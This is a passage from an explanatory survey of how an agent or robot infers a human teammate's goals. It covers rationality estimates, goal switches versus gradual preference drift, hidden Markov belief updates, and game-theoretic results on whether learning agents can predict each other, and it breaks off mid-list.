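A persistently low estimate of β may also mean that the person is acting sensibly for a reason that the candidate goals don't include. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats a low β as a warning of this. In its example, someone keeps pushing a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. None of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance from the table, so the pushes look pointless under all of them, and the robot's estimate of β is low for every candidate. The robot therefore learns little from the pushes. With a fixed, high β, it would adopt whichever wrong objective fit them best.

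Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when a person's objective is missing from the robot's candidates, the robot can mistake the mismatch for slight noise, especially if it has many candidates and can find one that roughly fits each push. They expect that only more varied input will reveal the problem, because eventually no single candidate will explain all of it.

β alone can't show whether the cook's apparent mistakes are random. Suppose the cook takes 22 onions and 8 tomatoes in 30 choices, which again gives a β of about 1 if the gap is 1. Suppose also that a colleague was standing in front of the onions all eight times the cook took a tomato, and at no other time. If the tomatoes were random slips, the chance of such a match would be about one in six million. The estimate of β would be the same without this pattern, because it depends on how many tomatoes the cook took, not when. A helper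 should therefore check whether apparent mistakes cluster in particular situations. The check works only if the helper has recorded the relevant circumstance, and with many circumstances to compare, a few weak patterns will appear by chance.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task a separate β, which is high when a person's demonstrations are consistent on that feature and low when they vary. A low β means that the demonstrations contain little information about the feature, so the robot can ask for an explanation of it. The method takes its list of features as given, so it can find a feature that the person neglected to demonstrate but not one that the designer never thought of. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also uses targeted questions about preferences when demonstrations leave the reward unclear.

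The observer can also assume less about the person. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, study what a robot can learn when someone interrupts and redirects it. They assume only that the person preferred the corrected movement to the one the robot had planned, and that the person thought the robot's behaviour had been getting worse before the interruption. The corrected movement need not be the best possible one. In tests on 876 corrections from 120 people, comparing the corrected movement with the planned one was especially useful for inferring the person's goal, and the moments before the interruption helped predict when people would step in. Using both sources of information worked well for inferring goals and predicting interruptions, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data.

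## Telling a changed goal from a mistake, and tracking the change

Most methods for inferring a teammate's goal assume the goal stays the same for the whole task. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), which covers agents that work with unfamiliar partners, describes this assumption as typical of methods that choose from a list of teammate types. But people change their minds, get tired and learn as they work. When a teammate does something unexpected, an observer has to decide whether it was a slip or the first sign of a change.

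### Four explanations for one search

Suppose an explorer values evacuating a victim at 0.50 and searching a room at 0.20. Three times, the explorer has been in an unsearched room, with another unsearched room next door, while the medic waited beside a ready victim two moves away. With later rewards discounted by 0.9 per step, helping was worth 0.405 to the explorer and searching both rooms was worth 0.362. The explorer came to help all three times, but the fourth time it searches instead.

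The explorer may not have changed, and only the medic's belief may be changing. The explorer may instead have switched abruptly from one goal to another (a *goal switch*), or its reward function may have changed gradually (*preference drift*). Or it may have learned something or adapted to its partner, which changed its policy but not its rewards.

| What changed | How this explains the search | What further evidence would point to it |
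|---|---|---|
| Only the medic's belief | With β = 10, the explorer has always searched 39% of the time in this situation. Three helpful choices in a row made the medic too sure of its help. | Over many repeats, the explorer keeps searching about 39% of the time, with no trend. |
| The explorer's goal | The explorer has given up on evacuations and wants to finish searching the floor. | From one moment on, it also ignores victims who are very close. |
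| The explorer's preferences | The value of searching has crept up from 0.20 and passed 0.224, where searching becomes the better option. | It stops helping with distant victims first and with nearer ones later. |
| The explorer's policy | The explorer has noticed that the medic walks off one time in five, so helping is now worth only 0.324. | It comes at once when it can see that the medic is certain to stay. |

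The medic can't tell which explanation is right from the change in their own belief, because that belief changes in all four cases. The medic needs to see the explorer in other situations, or in the same situation again.

A gradual drift in a teammate's goal is easy to mistake for a sudden switch. An explorer who nearly always takes the better option will keep helping while the value of searching rises from 0.20 to 0.22, then stop when it passes 0.224. A medic who saw only this kind of choice would see a sudden change. But a victim one move away is worth 0.450, so a drifting explorer would keep helping such victims until the value of searching reached about 0.249. The medic can detect the drift by watching choices with different stakes, because the explorer's behaviour changes at a different time in each.

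The medic needs to tell a change in the explorer's policy from a change in the explorer's goal because the two call for opposite responses. If the explorer stays away because the medic tends to leave, the medic should wait more reliably. But a medic who concludes that the explorer no longer cares about evacuations will probably leave sooner, which gives the explorer even more reason to search.

### Why a belief that never forgets fails

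Suppose the medic considers only two goals for the explorer, evacuating and searching, and each action is three times as likely under the explorer's actual goal as under the other. After ten actions, ordinary Bayesian updating gives odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of the actual goal.

Now the explorer switches goals. Each new action divides the odds by three, so the medic is back to even odds after ten actions and favours the new goal after the eleventh. If the old goal had lasted for 100 actions, the medic would need 101. The medic's confidence is justified if the goal can never change, but its hypotheses don't include a change of goal partway through.

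The remedy is to allow for a switch before considering each new action. Suppose the medic assumes a 5% chance that the explorer switches at each step. If the current odds are o, they first become

(0.95 × o + 0.05) / (0.05 × o + 0.95)

and the new action then multiplies or divides them by three. Starting from even odds, ten actions towards the same goal raise the odds to 3, 7.9, 16.9, 26.9 and so on, until they level off near 38 to 1. They can't keep growing because the medic is never more than 95% sure of the goal before it sees the next action. Contrary actions then reduce the odds to 4.2, 1.2 and 0.38, so three are enough to reverse the belief.

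The allowance for switching also means that three slips in a row cause a false alarm. If the explorer has two options and acts against its goal a quarter of the time, the first run of three slips comes after 84 actions on average. Without the allowance, the same three slips would have reduced the odds from 59,049:1 to 2,187:1, which makes no practical difference. The false alarm is short, because the next action towards the true goal brings the odds back to 1.3:1 in that goal's favour, but the medic may have walked off by then.

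Assuming a higher chance of a switch lets the medic detect real switches sooner but causes more false alarms. With a chance of 1%, the odds level off near 198 to 1, and four contrary actions in a row reverse them. Four slips in a row would also reverse them, but the first such run comes after 340 actions on average. With a chance of 20%, a single contrary action reverses the odds, so the medic will react to almost every slip.

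The order of the actions now matters too, because scattered exceptions look like slips, while exceptions grouped at the end look like a new goal. Suppose seven of the explorer's ten actions point to evacuating and three point to searching. Ordinary updating gives odds of 81 to 1 for evacuating, whatever the order. If the medic allows for a 5% chance of switching goals, the odds are about 15 to 1 for evacuating when the search actions come second, fifth and eighth, but 2.6 to 1 for searching when they are the last three.

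### The update as a hidden Markov model

The calculation above uses a small *hidden Markov model*, which describes a hidden quantity that changes over time and produces something visible at each step. Here the hidden quantity is the teammate's goal, and the visible result is an action. The model assumes that the next goal depends only on the current one, and that each action depends only on the current goal and the state of the task.

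Let b(g) be the observer's belief in goal g after the previous action, and let P(g′ | g) be the chance that a teammate with goal g has goal g′ one step later. The observer first works out how likely each goal is before seeing the new action, by adding up all the ways in which the teammate could have arrived at it:

b⁻(g′) = Σ P(g′ | g) × b(g)

The sum runs over all the goals the teammate might have had. The observer then sees action a in state s and applies Bayes' rule as usual:

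b′(g′) ∝ P(a | s, g′) × b⁻(g′)

If goals never change, P(g′ | g) is 1 when the two goals are the same and 0 otherwise, and the update reduces to the ordinary one. With n goals, a switching chance of ε and no reason to expect one new goal more than another, the first step becomes

b⁻(g′) = (1 − ε) × b(g′) + ε × (1 − b(g′)) / (n − 1)

This also prevents a goal's probability from staying at zero. With 30 goals and ε = 0.05, the probability of a goal that the observer had ruled out rises to 0.17%, and a few actions that fit that goal can then make it the most probable one.

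A constant ε of 5% means that a goal lasts 20 steps on average and has the same chance of ending at each step. People are more likely to switch when they finish a job or when an event interrupts them, such as an alarm going off. The observer can allow for this by making P(g′ | g) depend on the state, but it then has to know which events tend to make people switch.

### Forgetting, sliding windows and change detection

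Observers often use simpler methods that don't require a model of how goals change. *Forgetting* weakens old evidence by a fixed proportion at each step. One version raises every old probability to a power λ below 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

b′(g) ∝ P(a | s, g) × b(g)^λ

With λ = 0.7, an action has 70% of its original influence after one step and about 3% after ten. A constant step size has a similar effect in learning algorithms. In an ordinary average, the hundredth observation counts for only 1%, so the average hardly responds to a change. With a constant step size of 10%, the latest observation always counts for 10%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a constant step size for this reason, and analyses how well the resulting estimates follow a reward function that occasionally jumps.

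A *sliding window* uses only the last few actions. *Change detection* uses all the evidence until it detects a change. A simple detector keeps a score that rises by 1 with each unexpected action and falls by 1 with each expected one, but never below zero. When the score reaches a threshold, the observer discards its old belief and starts again from the actions that triggered the detection.

The table applies each method to the medic's problem.

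| Method | Odds after ten actions towards one goal | Contrary actions needed to reverse them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 59,049 to 1 | 11 |
| Hidden Markov model, 5% chance of a switch | 38 to 1 | 3 |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | 35 to 1 | 2 |
| Window of five actions | 243 to 1 | 3 |
| Change detection with a threshold of 3 | 59,049 to 1 | 3 |

If the explorer really does switch 5% of the time, the right odds are 38 to 1. The window and the detector give higher odds without seeming to react more slowly, but an observer who trusts those odds will take risks that the evidence doesn't justify. The window also discards useful evidence when nothing has changed. If the next five actions fit both goals equally well, an observer using the window returns to even odds, while one using the hidden Markov model still favours the old goal by 3.5 to 1.

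Change detection suits teammates who rarely change, or who may change to something the observer had dismissed. The survey of ad hoc teamwork describes ConvCPD, a method for teammates who can switch between known types. It turns the likelihood of each type over time into a kind of image, then uses a neural network to detect the pattern that marks a change. According to the survey, this is useful when the observer had given the new type a low or zero probability.

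### A robot that checks whether the goal has changed

Discarding old evidence is especially harmful when different goals share steps. Chopping vegetables helps with both a salad and a stew, so someone who switches from one to the other has still done something useful. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that estimates which past actions still matter. In their example, a robot is helping a mason lay bricks when a rainstorm sends the crew indoors to put up drywall. The water the robot has fetched is still useful for rinsing tools, but more mortar would be a waste, and the site is too noisy for the mason to explain the change.

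They developed the method for a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns. The robot has a list of recipes and a large collection of action sequences that would complete each one. It follows these steps:

1. It keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each a guess about which actions still matter, and adds every new action to all of them.
2. It checks whether each subset fits a stored sequence for some recipe. As long as at least one does, the robot assumes that the goal is the same. If none does, it concludes that the person has switched.
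3. After a switch, it ranks the person's past actions by how many stored sequences include them. It drops the least common actions first, until the remaining ones and the latest action could all belong to one recipe. It repeats this until it has three such subsets or runs out of possibilities.
4. It chooses an action that is likely to help under these subsets and to make the person reveal the new goal.

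The last step relies on what Ghose and colleagues call *differentiating actions*, which help with only a few of the possible goals. Suppose the person could be making a smoothie, a parfait or oatmeal. Fetching berries helps with all three, fetching a glass with two, and switching on the blender with one. If the person fetches the berries, the robot learns nothing about which dish they are making. So the robot fetches the berries itself. Since nobody can repeat an action, the person then has to do something more specific.

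To plan this, the robot considers possible sequences of turns. For each sequence, it counts how many plausible recipes each of the robot's actions helps with and adds up the counts. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. It doesn't count the person's actions because that would favour sequences in which the person does something that fits every recipe. The robot looks three turns ahead, considers the five most likely actions at each turn, and takes two to five seconds to decide. A separate classifier, trained on 300,000 simulated sequences, estimates the probability of each recipe.

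Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in simulation with 30 recipes. The simulated person could start with any recipe and switch to any of the other 29, which gives 870 pairs of goals. There were three versions of this person. One never switched, another switched without making mistakes, and the third switched with a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. A run without mistakes averaged 28.7 steps, about half of them the person's, so the error-prone version typically made one or two mistakes per run.

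They compared four methods:

| Method | Does it allow for a change of goal? | Does it act to reveal the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| The new method | Yes | Yes |
| Recursive Bayesian | Yes | No |
| Critical Decision Points | No | Yes |
| Information Gain Maximization | No | Yes |

Recursive Bayesian uses the hidden Markov update derived above, then chooses a robot action that helps with mostly the same recipes as the person's latest action.

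When the goal stayed fixed, the new method and Recursive Bayesian both made their last wrong guess about halfway through, earlier than the other two methods. When the goal changed, the new method did best, both with and without mistakes. It identified the new recipe sooner, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and was right more of the time. It also needed few extra steps with all three simulated people.

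The comparison can't show how much of this comes from detecting the switch, because the new method is the only one that both allows for a change and acts to reveal the goal. Ghose and colleagues did not test a version that only observes. Acting to reveal the goal probably helps on its own. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) reports that a robot using Critical Decision Points inferred goals earlier in a cooking task than one using Bayesian Delegation, which relies on observation.

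The test for a switch also can't distinguish a slip from a change of goal. If someone making a salad picks up chocolate by accident, none of the tracked subsets fits a recipe any more, and the robot reacts as if the person had changed their mind. The good results with the error-prone person suggest that the robot recovers from such false alarms, presumably because it keeps the actions that many recipes share, but none of the measures counts the false alarms.

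Ghose and colleagues also ran a demonstration with a physical robot and one of the researchers, who began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. With the new method, the robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, then fetched oatmeal and added fruit. With Recursive Bayesian, the robot detected the change only at the final step. The researcher made no mistakes, performed the same revealing action in both runs, and said each action aloud so that the robot could recognise it. The demonstration therefore shows that the system runs on a real robot, but provides little evidence of how well it would work with an ordinary cook or on a noisy building site.

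Ghose and colleagues limited each simulated person to at most one switch per run to keep the trials comparable, but the method doesn't need this limit. The fixed list of recipes is a more serious restriction, because someone who invents a dish would seem to switch recipes again and again. The method also relies heavily on the rule against repeating actions. If the person could fetch more berries, or simply wait, the robot could not so easily force a choice that reveals their goal.

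### How people follow a changing goal

Baker and colleagues begin their maze study with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand such as posting a letter. These explanations correspond roughly to their three models, which assume a fixed goal, a changing goal, and a stop on the way.

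The changing-goal model, which matched people's judgements best in the first two experiments, is a hidden Markov model. Its advantage is clearest in the trials where the dot passed a gap in the wall without going through it. Halfway along, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, which was straight through the gap. When the dot then took one step towards B, they immediately reversed their judgement. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, because one step was weaker evidence than the whole earlier path.

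A change of goal can also be mistaken for noise. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's judgements best with a β of 0.5, while the model with changing goals fitted best with 2.0. The fixed-goal model could explain a change of direction only as noise in the dot's movement, which meant a lower β. An observer who estimates β but not goal switches will probably make the same error and judge a reliable teammate who has changed their mind to be careless.

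The chance of a goal switch that best matched people's answers was 25% per move when they judged the current goal, and 65% when they saw the path up to its last judgement point and judged the goal at an earlier moment. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task may have encouraged people to think of goals as changing. People may therefore not have one fixed expectation about how often others change goals.

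Allowing for switches also leads to errors when the goal is stable but complicated. In the third experiment, which had repeated detours, the changing-goal model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with people's. The model treated each detour as a change of goal and so predicted more arbitrary changes, whereas people expected the same detour again. A repeated detour is therefore good evidence of a stable, more complicated goal rather than a switch.

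People can also learn how changeable someone is. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) studied 16 pairs of men playing a betting game. In each of 192 rounds, the player bet on blue or green after seeing a pie chart of the true odds. The adviser got a better hint, right 80% of the time, and held up a blue or green card as advice.

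The adviser's payment gave him reasons to switch between helping and misleading the player. The player's score rose with correct bets, and he earned a bonus for finishing above 65 points and a larger one above 115. The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50, and a smaller one if the player finished between 95 and 110. He therefore had reason to help at first, to mislead the player once the score was in the lower range, and to help again if the score rose above it. The player knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change, but didn't know what the incentives were.

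Diaconescu and colleagues fitted 12 models to the players' choices. In the simplest learning model, the player changes his estimate of the advice by a fixed fraction of each error. Suppose he thinks the advice is right 80% of the time, and it turns out to be wrong. His estimate falls to 72% with a learning rate of 0.1, and to 48% with a rate of 0.4. The higher rate is better if the adviser has changed sides, but it makes the player overreact if the adviser was only unlucky with his hint.

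The most elaborate model lets the learning rate vary. The player estimates the adviser's current tendency to give good advice, x₂, and also how quickly that tendency is changing, x₃. From one round to the next, the tendency takes a random step whose variance is

exp(κ × x₃ + ω)

where ω sets the usual amount of change and κ says how strongly the second estimate affects the first. When a player believes that his adviser's intentions are changing quickly, he expects larger steps and learns more from each surprise.

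In the version of this model that best explained the players' behaviour, players also acted less consistently on their beliefs when they thought the adviser was changeable. This version had an estimated 0.78 probability of describing a randomly chosen player, compared with 0.04 for the runner-up. Its estimates matched the players' occasional ratings of their advisers as helpful, uninformative or misleading, while those of the model with a fixed learning rate did not.

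It is less certain that the players were tracking intentions. In a control task, a blindfolded adviser picked cards from six decks, some of which were usually right and others usually wrong. The players again adjusted to how quickly the accuracy of the advice was changing, although the adviser wasn't trying to help or mislead them. They gave this advice less weight than deliberate advice (0.28 compared with 0.39, where 1 means ignoring the pie chart). Tracking how fast something changes seems to be a general skill that people also apply to one another. The game was also partly competitive, so cooperative partners may behave differently.

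*Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, which builds on the same game, separates *volatility*, meaning changes in the adviser's strategy, from *stochasticity*, meaning noise in the advice while the strategy stays the same. A surprise is evidence of both, but the player should learn less from each piece of bad advice when there is more noise, and more when there is more volatility. A machine teammate could learn to tell the two apart by keeping several candidate values of β and of the switching chance, and updating its beliefs about them and about the goal together.

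### When preferences drift

The hidden Markov update can also follow gradual drift. The observer lists closely spaced profiles, such as explorers who value searching at 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, and assumes a teammate can move only between neighbouring ones, so the belief shifts gradually along the scale. This works well for one or two weights, but the list grows quickly when more weights can change.

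Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, avoid the list by building the reward function from a few fixed maps whose importance changes over time:

r_t(s) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

Each map u assigns a reward to every place. Each weight α changes by a small random amount from one moment to the next, so large sudden changes are unlikely. The method alternately improves the maps and the weights until together they fit the recorded behaviour.

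Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. For thirsty mice, it found one map with a high reward at the water spout and another with a high reward at the entrance. Water mattered most when a mouse entered the maze, and the entrance became more rewarding after about six seconds. The method predicted new recordings much better than methods with a fixed reward function. However, it needs over a hundred recordings, which is more data than a medic has after knowing the explorer for one morning. Ashwood and colleagues also point out that a single decision may reveal nothing about which map is active.

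A reward function that can change at any time is also harder to identify. In the extreme case, it can fit any behaviour, because the cook could want to do exactly what they do at each moment. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore looks for reward functions that switch as few times as possible, or that combine a small set of shared features. The random steps in the mouse study also constrain the changes, by making large ones improbable.

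In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) argue that the mice switched between goals rather than drifting. Their method assumes a small number of reward functions and a hidden Markov chain that determines which one is active. It first uses the whole recording to estimate how likely each reward function was to be active at each step. It then refits each reward function to the steps that probably belong to it, and repeats both stages until the estimates settle. On the same maze recordings, this method predicted the animals' behaviour better than the drift model. With two reward functions, it inferred that thirsty mice headed for water, then switched to going home and rarely switched back.

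This is reasonable evidence for switching, but part of the advantage probably comes from Zhu and colleagues' method being better at estimating rewards in general. In a simulated maze, it also beat the drift model when both had only one reward function and neither could represent a change. The simulated animal was also designed to switch goals abruptly, which favours a switching model. Even so, the drift model at its best setting recovered the animal's main goal more accurately, with an error of 2.97 compared with 5.58, and did badly only on the goal of giving up.

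The two accounts of the mice may be more compatible than they look. The drift model uses the same weights for every recording at a given time after entry, so if each mouse switches abruptly, but some after four seconds and others after ten, the shared weights will change gradually. When Zhu and colleagues averaged their own estimates over 200 recordings, the probability that a mouse was heading for water likewise declined smoothly. To tell whether a particular teammate switches or drifts, an observer should therefore look at that person's behaviour one episode at a time.

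Both methods attribute every change in behaviour to a change in rewards, which is a problem when the animal is learning. Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Each time a mouse had learned to choose the working spout, the water switched to the other. The method divided the behaviour into three intentions, which they called exploitation, disengagement and exploration. Exploration appeared mainly just after a switch and lasted only a few trials. The mice presumably wanted water the whole time and were finding out where it was, so at least some of these apparent changes of intention may be changes of policy under a constant reward.

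*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the two. Its model also switches between reward functions, but lets rewards and policies depend on what the animal has recently done and seen. It outperformed models without this dependence in tests on data from both simulated and real animals. The medic could similarly record what the explorer has just experienced as well as what it does. An explorer who stops helping right after the medic has walked off twice has probably learned something about the medic.

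## Whether two agents that adapt to each other can learn to predict each other

When the medic and the explorer adapt to each other, each tries to predict behaviour that depends partly on their own. Young (2007) explains in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that learning about someone who is also learning changes the thing to be learned. The medic acts on a new belief, the explorer sees the action and adjusts, and the medic's belief may then be out of date.

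This can happen even when both know exactly what the other wants.

### Two drivers on a narrow road

Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road that runs from east to west, and both are on the north side. They can pass safely only if they are on different sides. The drivers want the same thing and both know it, but they cannot signal. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, use a similar example to show why the order of theory of mind matters:

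- An order-0 driver treats the other car as part of the surroundings. It is on the north side, so the driver moves south.
- An order-1 driver assumes that the other driver is order 0 and will move south, so it stays on the north side.
- An order-2 driver assumes that the other driver is order 1 and will stay on the north side, so it moves south.

The pattern continues, with even-order drivers moving and odd-order drivers staying. An order-1 driver safely passes an order-0 or order-2 driver. Two order-1 drivers stay and block each other. Two order-0 drivers move south, meet there, and move back.

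Reasoning more deeply doesn't solve this. A driver who reasons exactly one level deeper than the other will pass safely, but if both go one level deeper, they are stuck again. Each driver therefore needs to find out how the other reasons, and can do so only by observing what the other does.

### When Bayesian players learn to predict each other

Economists study this problem with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. A *strategy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. A player has learned to predict another when their forecasts come close to the other's actual probabilities. If the other player chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, a forecast of 50% for each is perfect, even though nobody can tell which action will come next.

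In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players will learn to predict each other if four conditions hold:

1. Each player knows their own payoffs and sees everyone's actions.
2. Each player has a belief about the others' strategies and updates it by Bayes' rule.
3. Each player chooses a best response to that belief, taking future rounds into account.
4. Each player's initial belief gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. Kalai and Lehrer called this a *grain of truth*.

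Under these conditions, play also comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The result depends mainly on the fourth condition. Suppose player A initially gives a 1% chance to player B's true strategy, and that strategy involves no randomness. A's beliefs must then give B's whole sequence of actions a probability of at least 1%, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. Each time B takes an action to which A gave a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves. Seven halvings would bring it to 1/128 or lower, which is below 1%, so B can surprise A this badly at most six times, however long they play.

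This also avoids the original puzzle, at least in principle. B's behaviour may change constantly in response to A, but B responds by a fixed rule. A has to learn that rule, which is part of B's strategy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) first shows that the players reach a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each responds well to a belief that fits what happens. A second theorem shows that this play is close to an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

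### Why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee

It is hard to make the players' initial beliefs broad enough to include the true strategies, because each player's true strategy is a best response to a belief about the other. Broadening the beliefs therefore also changes the strategies they need to include.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use the example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they include the strategy the other actually uses. The players end up either cooperating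 forever or defecting forever. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian planner usually has to be more powerful than the partners it plans for.

The two drivers can have the same problem. Suppose they meet every day, and each believes that the other takes the north side with a fixed but unknown probability, all values being equally likely at first. On the first day both take the north side. Each now estimates a two-thirds chance that the other will do so again, so both take the south side on the second day. The estimates return to one half, which leaves each driver indifferent. If both settle ties by going north, they will alternate between north and south together forever. Each will become convinced that the other is flipping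 a coin, although the other's choices follow a regular pattern, because neither considered that the other might react to what happened the day before.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough and each player responds optimally, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends this result by showing that, in a large class of games, no beliefs can meet three conditions at once. Roughly, the players must be able to learn any strategy in a set, the set must contain a good response to their beliefs, and it must be diverse enough that it does not build in an agreement between them.

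Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, explains the conflict through what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". Suppose one driver always takes the north side. A diverse set of strategies will include another driver who does the same. But a driver who can learn any strategy in the set will discover this and then want to go south, so always going north is not a good response in every situation the driver might face. In games of this type, every strategy has a twin that causes this problem.

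Norman replies that the evil twin also harms itself. If both drivers learn and respond well, they won't keep blocking each other, so they only need to be able to learn behaviour that can result from good responses.

Suppose a safe pass is worth 5 to each driver and a failure is worth 0. Against someone who picks a side by flipping a coin, a driver can expect 2.5. A driver who commits to one side gets 0 if the other driver does whatever is worst for the committed driver. Nachbar's result applies because 0 is less than 2.5. Norman instead considers the case where the other driver does what is best for itself. The committed driver then gets 5, which is more than 2.5, so the obstacle disappears. Rational learning is therefore possible in many coordination games, but only with suitable initial beliefs, which the drivers who alternated forever did not have.

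### A game in which rational players cannot predict each other

Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately. This holds whatever they believe at first and however they learn.

Their example is matching pennies. Players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. If the pennies match, B buys A a prize, and if not, A buys B one. If the prize is always a dollar and each extra dollar is worth the same to them, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. They can predict each other's probabilities perfectly. Foster and Young then make the prize depend on the coins:

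| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a cola |
| A plays tails | A buys B crisps | B buys A a milkshake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for it. Suppose for now that both care only about the current round. The argument has four steps:

1. If A expects tails from B, A plays tails. If B predicts this, B plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Every pair of definite choices fails in this way, because one player always wants to change.
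2. If both players predict well, at least one of them must therefore be choosing at random.
3. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same.
4. B's forecast of A depends on the history of play, and by any given round there are only finitely many possible histories. B's own tastes can't affect the forecast, because A doesn't know them and so can't act on them. Only very special tastes would make B exactly indifferent. If tastes can take any value in a range, the probability of having such tastes is zero.

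For example, suppose B expects A to play heads half the time, values every prize at 1 and counts paying for any prize as a loss of 1. Both options are then worth 0 to B. If B instead values cola at 1.001, tails is worth 0.0005 and heads is still worth 0, so B always plays tails. But if A predicted that, A would always play tails too, and B's forecast would be wrong. So at least one of them must be predicting badly in every round.

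Foster and Young show that patience doesn't solve the problem, even though patient players can reward and punish each other over many rounds. If both predicted well, neither could expect to gain much at the other's expense, and any player who clearly favoured one coin would be easy to exploit. Both would therefore have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact coincidence in their payoffs. The theorem applies when small random amounts are added to the payoffs of a two-player game in which one player wins what the other loses and every equilibrium requires both to randomise over all their actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and the players don't come close to equilibrium.

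An outside observer may still find regularities in the agents' average behaviour. In matching pennies, if each player always responds to the other's past frequencies, their overall frequencies will be close to the equilibrium, even though they never learn to predict each other from round to round.

According to Young, the theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the unknown payoffs can take any value in an interval. If they must come from a finite list, such as a list of reward profiles, players may be able to tailor their forecasts to it. The second is that players optimise exactly. If B instead followed the softmax rule with β = 1 and liked cola a thousandth more, B would play tails about 50.01% of the time, so A's forecast of 50% would be nearly perfect. A little noise in people's choices can therefore make the probabilities of those choices easier to forecast. Young considers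 the first assumption more important because people realistically don't know each other's payoffs exactly, whereas there is little support for the idea that they optimise exactly.

### What changes when the players want the same thing

The first step of Foster and Young's argument fails in the narrow-road example because being predictable helps both drivers. If one driver predicts that the other is about to go north, the first goes south, which is what the other wanted. Foster and Young extend their result to every finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed random amounts, but there they prove only that failure has some positive probability. The failure arises because these random amounts occasionally turn the game into one like matching pennies. Teammates who know they share their main aim can mostly disregard that possibility.

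Agents that predict each other well can still fail to coordinate. Suppose each driver flips a coin to choose a side. Each can forecast the other's probabilities perfectly, and neither can do better by choosing differently, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. But they block each other half the time. So even when a theorem guarantees convergence to equilibrium, the equilibrium may be a bad one.

Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, argue that rational players with identical interests may never coordinate. Two drivers who meet on a road every day could both keep taking the north side, each expecting the other to see the problem and move tomorrow. Nothing that has happened so far can refute that expectation. Even after they pass safely once, they could either keep their sides or swap every day. Either plan works if both drivers follow it, but if one keeps the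 same side and the other swaps, they will block each other the next day.

Goyal and Janssen conclude that people need some shared convention before they can learn another one. They make the same point about Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because players whose beliefs give weight to each other's actual strategies already agree to some extent about which patterns to expect. Their argument shows that rationality alone doesn't guarantee coordination, though they acknowledge that people are generally very good at coordinating.

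A small convention can be enough for two agents to learn to predict each other. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, describe players who use precedents to reach and maintain coordination. For example, two drivers who meet every day could each pick a side of the road at random until they pass safely, then keep that side. They would have a 50% chance of success each day and need two days on average. The only convention they need is to repeat a successful choice.

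Two players can find it easier to coordinate with three options than with two. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) studies players who must pick the same option from several that look alike, guided only by the history of play. If two players pick different options out of three, exactly one option remains untried. Both can choose it next, so they can be sure of success by the second round. With two options, a mismatch leaves no untried option for them to choose.

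### Learning by testing and replacing a hypothesis

In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young offer a way around their own impossibility result. Players no longer keep a belief over all strategies. Each adopts one hypothesis about the other and drops it if it fails a test. Young describes a simple version:

1. Pick a hypothesis at random, such as "the other driver takes the north side 90% of the time".
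2. Usually play the best response to it, but sometimes do something else.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/s, where s is a large number.
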